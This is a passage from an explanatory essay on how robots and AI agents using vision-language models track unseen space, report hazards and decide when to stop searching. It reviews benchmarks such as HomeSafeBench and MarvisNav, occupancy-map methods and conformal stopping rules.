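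The stopping rule shows why a car's speed matters even before anyone is in view. With a half-second delay and hard braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 metres from 10 mph. The delay and braking rate are illustrative, and neither agency's record gives the distance at which the girl came into view, so these figures can't show what speed would have prevented the collision.

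Engineers have to make assumptions about who might come out of a hidden gap before they can calculate a safe speed for passing it. The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about the foreseeable behaviour of other road users, including hidden ones, that safety models for automated vehicles should include. It doesn't specify values, such as how fast a hidden pedestrian might run. Those values matter because a car that assumed a child could run out from behind every parked vehicle would have to drive very slowly on most city streets.

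Both agencies identify the system that hit the girl as Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system, and neither record mentions a vision-language model. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a two-part design in which one part combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and the other, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets complicated scenes. Waymo (2026) described the same division in August. If the car in Santa Monica used this design, the vision-language model probably didn't control the emergency braking. It could have had a role in judging beforehand that the scene called for a lower speed, but the public records don't show what set the speed.

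If a separate planner with an occupancy map controls a robot's movement, it can limit the harm when a vision-language model loses track of what it has seen, by keeping the robot from rushing into unseen space. But the planner can't correct the model's false report that a room is safe, and it won't stop the model from turning on a stove with a towel on it.

### Reporting on a room after a partial check

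*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models inspect a room for hazards. The model controls an agent in a simulated home and sees only what is in front of the agent. It can walk forward, turn, look up or down, report a hazard, or end the inspection. It has at most 20 steps, and all its earlier images and actions stay in its context. The prompt describes the types of hazard but not how many there are.

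There are five types:

- Fire, such as a pillow on a stove.
- Electric shock, such as a microwave in a sink.
- Falling objects, such as a coffee pot near the edge of a fridge top.
- Tripping, such as a bowl in a walkway.
- Danger to children, such as a knife on a coffee table.

Annotators marked risky places in the rooms, and a program created hazards by putting suitable objects there. GPT-5.5 then examined ten views of each of the 3,042 hazards and kept the 580 that were clearly visible and convincing. A person checked 116 of these and found no errors. The researchers combined the hazards in the test rooms into 1,000 tasks with one to five hazards each, 3,000 hazards in total. Each task covers a single room, so the benchmark tests whether a model checks all of that room, not whether it visits every room. The 1,000 tasks all take place in the same four rooms, which limits their variety.

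A report counts as correct if GPT-5.5 judges that both the type of hazard and the object match. The table shows the results for the five commercial models and for a person who did 50 of the tasks under the same rules.

| | Reports that were correct (precision) | Hazards found (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4% | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 31.2% | 30.8% |
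| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.8% | 14.0% | 20.1% |

Every model missed more than two-thirds of the hazards. On a looser score that checks only the type of hazard, the best F1 was 55.8%. The best models of late 2026 are newer than these and may well do better.

Yao and colleagues conclude that models systematically report too few hazards, which is true of most of the models but not of GPT-5.5. Its precision and recall imply that it made about 3,080 reports, slightly more than the number of hazards, and about 70% of those reports were wrong. It found 57% of the tripping hazards but only 9% of the fire hazards.

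An "all clear" from such an inspector is weak evidence that a room is safe. If half of all rooms contain one hazard and the inspector finds 31% of hazards, the earlier formula for "not found" reports shows that its "all clear" lowers the chance of a hazard only from 50% to 41%. The same report from someone who finds 98% of hazards lowers it to 2%.

In one example from the study, a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, inspected a kitchen with a microwave on the floor and a shirt on the stove. It looked down, walked a little, turned, and ended the inspection on the grounds that it had detected no visible hazards, though both danger areas had been partly in view. The score counts only reported hazards, so it would not have changed if the model had added that it hadn't looked closely at the stove.

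### Did the models overlook the hazards or never see them?

GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning in place and walked very little. The commercial models made most of their discoveries early, near where they started, and their scores levelled off well before step 20.

To find out how much exploring helped, the researchers took away some of the actions:

| F1 | All actions | No walking | Starting view only |
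|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.8% | 28.4% | 23.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 34.7% | 22.8% | 17.8% |

GPT-5.5 got three-quarters of its score from the first image alone, and being able to walk added only 2.4 points. Seed-2.0-Pro made better use of walking but still missed 70% of the hazards.

Yao and colleagues think the main problem is that models fail to recognize hazards, but they also say that the models covered little ground. Both explanations have some support. In the kitchen example, the model had the evidence partly in view and didn't report it. But GPT-5.5 had approved every hazard in the benchmark when it had ten well-chosen views, although it also had a description of the hazard to check and might not have recognized the hazards unprompted.

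The published scores don't separate hazards that the agent never saw from those it saw and ignored. The researchers could separate them in the simulator. When they prepared training examples, a program checked that the hazardous object filled at least 50 pixels of the agent's view. Running the same check on every missed hazard would show how many had never been in view. Without that count, the low scores show that these models are unreliable at inspecting for hazards, but not how much of the problem comes from losing track of what they haven't checked.

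The claim that a missed hazard could lead to an injury is also an inference, since the simulation did not measure injuries. A real household might notice the microwave without a robot's help. The danger is greater if people stop checking for themselves because the robot has told them the room is safe.

### When is it worth looking first?

A robot that stopped to inspect every unseen corner would be safe but useless, and one that neither entered unknown space nor looked into it could not leave the room it started in. The cautious planner's extra 50 metres in the forest are a mild example of how caution can make a robot less useful.

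Caution is worth its price in some cases and not in others. Let p be the chance that the unseen space contains a hazard, H the harm if the robot acts anyway, s the chance that a look would reveal the hazard in time, and L the cost of looking. The robot should look first, rather than act straight away, if

p × s × H > L

Suppose, as in the earlier bathroom calculation, that looking carries a loss of 1 and always reveals whether there is a hazard, so s is 1. A robot is about to push open a door, and there is a 5% chance that a box is leaning against the other side. If knocking over the box would be a loss of 2, looking first prevents an average loss of only 0.1, so the robot should just open the door. Now suppose the robot is about to turn on a stove, and there is a 0.1% chance that a cloth is lying on a burner it can't see. If a fire would be a loss of 10,000, looking first prevents an average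 loss of 10, so the robot should look, even though a hazard is fifty times less likely than at the door.

Looking helps less if the robot is bad at noticing hazards. If it overlooked 91% of fire hazards, as GPT-5.5 did in *HomeSafeBench*, looking at the stove would reduce the expected loss by only 0.9, to 9.1. The robot should then leave the stove off or ask a person to check. Looking specifically at the burners would probably work better than a general inspection of the room, but how much better is unknown.

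In these examples, it matters most whether the robot can undo the step. A robot that opens the wrong door can close it again, and it has learned what was behind the door. But if a robot throws out a box of papers, it is too late to find out afterwards that they were important. It is also too late for a drone to find out what is ahead once it has passed the last point where it could brake.

In a new place, a robot may have no good estimate of p. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018) notes that when parts of a space are unknown and not described by probabilities, it isn't clear what the best policy would be. A sensible fallback is to do the reversible steps first and put off the irreversible ones until the robot has looked. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of caution, since the robot could still open doors and walk into rooms freely.

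To act safely in a new kitchen, a robot needs a record of which parts it has already checked. Without one, it must either inspect the stove again every time it cooks or assume that its last look covered every burner.

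## Can outside maps, stopping rules or training close the gap?

An outside map helps a model reach unexplored floor space. In one test, a simulated robot found its target in 81% of searches when a program marked which possible routes led to unexplored space, up from 72% without the marks. Stopping rules can limit how often an agent rules out the right answer, but the published ones don't check how much of the building the agent has seen. Training can teach a model to decline or hedge, but no one seems to have trained a model to track which places it has seen.

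### Keeping the record outside the model

A program that fills in an occupancy map has to combine readings that sometimes disagree. The usual method stores a number L for each cell, the log-odds that the cell is occupied:

L = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the cell is occupied. L is zero when p is 0.5, positive when the cell is probably occupied and negative when it is probably free. The readings come from a depth camera, which measures the distance to the surface at each pixel. The program works as follows:

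1. It sets L to zero in every cell, so the whole map starts as unknown.
2. For each depth reading, it draws a line from the camera to the surface.
3. It lowers L in the cells that the line crosses and raises L in the cell where the line ends. It doesn't change the cells behind the surface.
4. It labels a cell free if p is low (say, below 0.35), occupied if p is high (above 0.65), and unknown otherwise.
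5. It lists the frontiers, where free cells touch unknown ones, as places to go.
6. The robot drives to one of them, and the program returns to step 2.

Each reading changes a cell by a fixed amount:

L_new = L_old + log(r / (1 − r))

r is the probability of occupancy that this reading alone would suggest. Suppose r is 0.7 for a cell where a line ends and 0.4 for a cell that a line crosses. The first kind of reading adds 0.85 to L and the second subtracts 0.41. Two lines that end in the same cell raise its p from 0.5 to 0.84, and a third line that passes through lowers it to 0.78.

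Old evidence can outweigh new evidence for too long. After 100 lines have crossed a cell, it takes 48 readings of a new obstacle before the cell counts as more likely occupied than free. Programs therefore usually cap L so that a recently moved chair shows up quickly.

A robot can also see that a patch of floor is free without looking closely enough to notice keys on it. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) therefore records free cells and explored cells separately. It uses the whole depth image to update which cells are free, but counts a cell as explored only if it appears in the middle half of the image's width and the lower half of its height, where things are closer to the robot.

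Aitha and Zakhor combined a frontier map with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The program lists up to five frontiers within three metres, and the model chooses one using the map and a photograph of each. If none are nearby, the robot returns to the nearest place where it had a choice of routes, and stops when no such place is left. In six simulated buildings, it covered between 94% and 99.9% of the space. The best of four exploration programs without a language model covered between 89% and 97%, so the model added only a few percentage points in each building.

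These coverage figures are generous because they assume the robot had a perfect view of five metres in every direction along its route. The program ignores frontiers that are shorter than 20 pixels or that the robot failed to reach. Ignoring them is sensible for driving, but the space behind them is still unseen, and the program could list them separately for the robot's owner.

### Showing the map to the model

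A model can have a record of explored places and still choose badly. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of presenting that record in MarvisNav, a system from October 2026 that searches homes for objects. Its program reduces the free space on the map to a network of paths with junctions and end points, then draws the model's choices on the camera image as lettered markers. Yellow marks an end point that borders unknown space, grey marks an explored end point, and cyan marks a junction with at least one unexplored branch. The model picks a letter, and a navigation program drives the robot to that point.

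The colours show what is left to explore, not where the robot has been. The robot may have passed through a junction that still has an unexplored branch, or seen all of a dead end without entering it.

The researchers compared six versions of the system on a benchmark of 1,000 searches in 36 scanned homes. All six versions used Gemini 3.5 Flash to make the choices.

| Use of the exploration record | Searches that found the target |
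|---|---|
| None | 71.9% |
| Text summary of the last ten places visited | 73.6% |
| Program filters out explored choices after the model has judged them | 74.3% |
| Program removes explored choices from the image beforehand | 75.0% |
| Separate markers beside visited places | 76.5% |
| Exploration state shown on each choice | 81.2% |

If each version ran on all 1,000 searches, chance could easily explain the 1.7-point gain from the text summary but is very unlikely to explain the 9.3-point gain from marking the choices. The last two versions differ both in where the marker is and in what it means, so comparing them doesn't show which change mattered more. A trial on a single scene suggests position matters, because Gemini scored an explored route above an unvisited one even when a "visited" marker was beside the explored one.

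With the marks, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B found the target in 76.0% of searches, more than Gemini 3.5 Flash did without any record. The system needed about four model calls per search when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23 and 55 for two other systems using the same model.

MarvisNav lost the advantage on a benchmark with larger buildings and more kinds of object, where it succeeded in 42.1% of searches and two earlier systems succeeded in 45.4% and 49.8%. On the 36 homes, about 60% of its remaining failures happened because it mistook something else for the target, which a better record of unseen space would not prevent.

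*3DGSNav*, from February 2026, stores the scene as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs, which a program can use to draw the view from any position. Where the robot has seen little, the cloud is thin and the drawing is see-through. The program draws the view all around the robot, finds the largest see-through area, and turns the camera towards it.

The same gaps appear in the pictures that the model uses to choose a route. The researchers painted these gaps purple because the model misread black and grey ones. They show examples of the mistakes but don't report success rates for different colours, so it is unclear how much the purple helps.

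The whole system's reported success rate on one benchmark was 80.0% when Gemini 3 Pro chose the frontiers and 50.0% when the choice was random. These figures seem to come from only about 60 searches, because some of the published rates, such as 61.67%, are impossible with the benchmark's full 2,000. If so, the two-point gain from showing the model the robot's earlier path amounts to about one search.

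Even with purple gaps and a top-down map, the model tended to prefer places with a weak hint of the target over completely unexplored ones. It also had trouble telling from the map whether a frontier led anywhere new.

### Estimating what unseen space contains

An unknown cell on a map gives no indication of what is likely to be there. People can supply some of that information. Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Sensor*, consider a robot that has a map of the furniture from an earlier visit and hears "I left my backpack on the table". A language model lists the tables the speaker could mean and gives each a weight w_i. A network that the researchers trained then predicts where the backpack would be in each case, as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution N with centre μ_i and spread V_i. The estimate for a position x is the weighted sum:

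P(x) = Σ_i w_i × N(x; μ_i, V_i)

For each cell, the program adds this to the evidence from the camera, as in the log-odds update. If the robot sees an empty table, the probability that the backpack is there falls.

To test calibration, the researchers compared each prediction's error with its predicted spread. Their score averages 3 for perfectly calibrated predictions in three dimensions, and higher scores mean overconfidence. The trained network scored 1.8 in homes it had trained on and 3.4 in new ones. A general language model that estimated the centres and spreads itself scored 72 and 172, respectively. At a score of 72, errors are about five times as large as the predicted spread implies.

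That overconfidence did harm when the researchers combined the estimates with recorded camera images from 44 runs in which the camera showed the target at some point. Compared with ignoring the remark, using it made the robot's belief about the target's location worse on average with each of the three general models they tried, but better with the trained network.

In ten other runs the target never came into view, so its location had to be inferred from the estimate alone. With the trained network, the final belief still put substantial probability on the right place in seven of them, compared with at most four for the general models. That is encouraging, but ten runs are too few to conclude much.

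The method also assigns no probability to anything outside the mapped area, which is the same mistake as giving an unseen room no chance of containing the keys, described in the first section. If the backpack is in a room the robot has never mapped, the estimate will be confidently wrong, however well calibrated it is elsewhere.

Bhattacharjee, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MatterDoor*, estimate hidden space from a single view through a doorway. An image generator extends the view into up to 100 possible versions of the room, and other programs turn each picture into a labelled 3D scene. A planner then looks for the path that most often succeeds:

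success(path) = (1/N) × (number of versions in which the path reaches the target without a collision)

N is the number of versions. To test the paths, the researchers replayed them in scans of the real rooms:

| What the planner assumed about the hidden part | Paths with a collision | Paths that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, and a random target position | 81.5% | 6.9% |
| One generated version, taken as true | 97.1% | 4.1% |
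| 100 generated versions | 42.8% | 23.1% |
| The real room | 7.5% | 100% |

Treating one plausible picture as fact was worse than having no picture. Using 100 pictures helped because the planner could detect where they differed. The robot still collided on 43% of its paths, so it should not act on these guesses alone. It made no new observations along the way, so the results don't show how well the guesses would work alongside them. Generating the pictures and planning a path took about three minutes, often long enough for a real robot to go to the door and look in.

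The pictures are also poor evidence that the target exists. The target appeared in 90% of the samples for rooms that did contain it, but the program had asked the generator to draw it. A vision-language model first checks whether the object could plausibly be in the room, but it approved 291 of the 856 requests for objects that the benchmark doesn't list there.

When a program stores a model's guess, it should label it as a guess. Suppose a model estimates a 70% probability that the keys are in the bedroom and a 30% probability that they are in the kitchen. If the program saves only "keys: bedroom" in its list of objects, the entry looks the same as one for an object the camera saw. The model may then report that the keys are in the bedroom without ever having opened the door.

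Even if a program saves the 70%, it might count the same guess twice. If it reads its own estimate back in as new evidence, the 70% becomes 84%, then 93% after another round, although the agent has seen nothing new. The same could happen in Naveen and colleagues' system if somebody repeated the remark about the backpack, because it treats every remark as independent evidence. To avoid this, the program needs to store the source of each estimate as well as the probability.

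### Deciding when to stop

In 2024, Ren and colleagues proposed a rule for deciding when a robot has seen enough to answer a multiple-choice question about a home, such as whether the stove is off. The rule uses conformal prediction, which gives guarantees for sets of candidate answers.

After each view, the program gets two kinds of number from a vision-language model. One is the probability f_y that the model gives to each answer y. The other is relevance, the probability that the model says "yes" when asked whether it is confident about answering from the current view. Each answer's score is

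s_y = relevance × (f_y − 1)

The score is never above zero. Suppose the program rules out any answer that scores below −0.5, and the model always gives "off" a probability of 90% and "on" 10%. When the robot faces a blank wall, relevance is 0.05, so "off" scores −0.005 and "on" scores −0.045, and the program keeps both. When the robot faces the stove, relevance is 0.9, so "off" scores −0.09 and "on" scores −0.81, and the program rules out "on". The program can therefore rule out hardly anything from an irrelevant view, however confident the model is.

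The threshold comes from practice runs:

1. The robot explores homes for 300 questions with known answers. For each run, the program records the lowest score that the right answer received at any step.
2. The user chooses how often the right answer should survive, say 90% of the time. The program then sets the threshold so that it would have survived in 271 of the 300 runs, slightly more than 90% to allow for the limited sample.
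3. In a new home, the program starts with all the answers. After each view, it removes those that score below the threshold, and they don't come back.
4. The robot stops when one answer is left.
5. If it reaches its step limit first, or if no answers are left, it gives the most probable answer from the most relevant view.

If the new questions and homes come from the same distribution as the practice ones, the right answer remains among the robot's possible answers in at least 90% of runs. The paper concludes that a robot left with one answer can have 90% confidence in it. This doesn't quite follow, because the guarantee is an average over all runs, including those that never get down to one answer. If only 40% of runs end with one answer, and the right answer is missing in 10% of all runs, up to a quarter of the single answers could be wrong.

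The guarantee also doesn't depend on how much of the building the robot has seen. The system maps explored space and uses the map to choose where to go, but not to decide when to stop. Suppose the owner asks whether there are any scissors in the house, and the robot looks into one likely drawer. If the model rates that view as highly relevant and "no" as very probable, the robot stops with every other drawer unchecked. Because the robot always gives an answer in step 5, it never reports that it hasn't seen enough.

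In simulated homes, a robot using the conformal rule took 71% of its allowed steps to answer 58% of questions correctly, compared with 85% when it stopped on relevance alone. A rule based only on the model's confidence in its answer often stopped the robot too early, because the model used at the time gave confident answers even when the robot faced an empty wall. On a real robot, the conformal rule led to correct answers on four of six questions, at a setting that guaranteed only 50%.

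The simulated test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of home. Its 500 questions came from 267 scanned homes, and the researchers split the questions at random between practice and testing, so many of the test homes had probably appeared in practice too. A guarantee based on tidy flats might fail without warning in a cluttered farmhouse.

Later work has mostly changed what the stopping rule measures. In *Efficient EQA*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) score how well each view matches the question and stop when a view scores more than three standard deviations above the average of the earlier ones. They calculate that an ordinary view would trigger this less than 0.13% of the time, but that assumes the scores follow a bell curve whose average and spread are already known. The program can stop after as few as ten views, and when it estimates the average and spread from only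 those ten, the chance is closer to 1% per view. They report over 15% higher accuracy and over 20% fewer steps than earlier methods, but their rule does not guarantee that the answer is right. It also compares views only with each other, so, like the rule it replaces, it does not measure coverage.

*CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide what robots should tell each other. A robot sends a message only if it is confident that something it has seen will help another robot's search. This cuts down on distracting messages, but a robot that has searched a room and found nothing useful sends no message. From the messages alone, its partner can't tell that room from one that nobody has entered.

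A stopping rule could account for coverage by combining the two kinds of record. If asked whether there were any scissors in the house, for example, the robot would answer "no" only when the conformal rule had excluded "yes" and the list of unchecked places was empty or short enough to read out to the owner.

### What training has and hasn't taught

Fine-tuning has taught models to decline questions about hidden objects, though they sometimes rely only on the question's wording. Training for persistence has made models stop less often, but they search the same regions again. In each case, the reward or the training examples concerned the answer, and none of this training rewarded a model for correctly reporting where it had looked.

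The evidence that gains carry over to new places is mixed. Training a model to hedge on videos filmed by an onlooker also helped with first-person videos, but the model trained on hidden furniture was tested on scenes from the same simulator. Calibration can carry over better than accuracy. In new homes, the stated uncertainty of the network in *Language as a Sensor* still roughly matched its errors on average, but those errors doubled, from 0.71 to 1.46 metres. Rescaling the general language model's uncertainty worked less well, bringing its score down to about 4 in familiar homes but only to between 8 and 10 in new ones.

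Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on 300 of their questions, which raised its success rate on the other 200 from 56.2% to 68.1%. They trained it to answer rather than to abstain, and some of the same homes probably again appeared in both the training and test questions.

Rewarding coverage would be easy in a simulator, but it would mainly teach a model to walk further. A model can cover 95% of a building and still be unable to tell which 5% it missed. To teach it to identify what it missed, the reward would have to depend on whether it correctly labels places as seen or unseen, checked against the simulator's record. If accuracy were scored separately for seen and unseen places and then averaged, a model that labels everything unseen would get only 50%. The training would also need matched pairs of routes, like those in the probe experiment proposed earlier, so that the model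 couldn't succeed just by learning which places usually go unseen, such as cellars and cupboards. Testing it in buildings from another source would show whether it had learned to track what it has seen or had only learned patterns specific to one simulator.

### Is an outside map enough?

A robot builder could reasonably argue that none of this training is necessary. A program with a depth camera can record which floor space the robot has seen, and the record remains after old images drop out of the model's context. In MarvisNav, that record helped more than a bigger model did. The program can also report unseen areas without the model, by listing the rooms that contain unknown cells.

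The argument is strong for open floor space if the map is accurate, which isn't guaranteed outside a simulator. *3DGSNav* reports that the depth camera on its real robot often failed at glass and shiny surfaces. A mirror can make a program mark a nonexistent room as seen. *Explore until Confident* also assumed in its simulated tests that the robot's position was always known exactly. A real robot with an error in its estimated position will mark the wrong cells as seen.

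The argument is weaker for closed containers. A program can store the inside of a drawer as unknown, as the humanoid robot described earlier does, but first something has to recognize that the object has a drawer. If the vision-language model mistakes a storage bench for an ordinary seat, the program won't record the inside of the bench as unknown.

Rooms that change raise a similar problem. The program can store when it last saw each place and give old observations less weight. If people move things on the kitchen table once every four hours on average, the chance that nobody has moved anything in the two hours since the last look is e^(−2/4), or about 61%. But the right rate differs between a kitchen table and a wardrobe in a guest room. A program with only a map has no way to choose the rate, while a language model with background knowledge about homes could at least make a sensible guess.

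Sometimes an agent's only evidence of a place is that someone mentioned it. If the owner mentions a cellar, an occupancy map still has no cells for it until the robot finds the stairs. A program could add "cellar, not yet seen" to a list, but only if the language model infers from the remark that there is a place the robot hasn't visited.

Most of these objections apply to maps that are too simple, and designers can extend those maps. An outside map greatly reduces what the model has to remember, but each extension still depends on the model to detect something, such as a lid, a busy table or a mention of a cellar.

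Reporting to the user is the hardest task to hand over to a map. A program can print a list of unchecked places, but when a user asks "Did you look everywhere?", the model has to connect the question to the list. The text summary in MarvisNav had only a small effect, which suggests that putting a record in the prompt may not be enough for a model to use it well. The tests of MarvisNav and *3DGSNav* measured whether the robot found the target, not whether the model could report afterwards what it had left unchecked.

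The model's answer also depends on which list it gets. In the flat, the list of frontiers is empty by the end, while the bedroom is still unseen, so a model with only that list could tell the owner that it has looked everywhere. If the program also gives it the map's unknown cells, the model has the information it needs to mention the bedroom.
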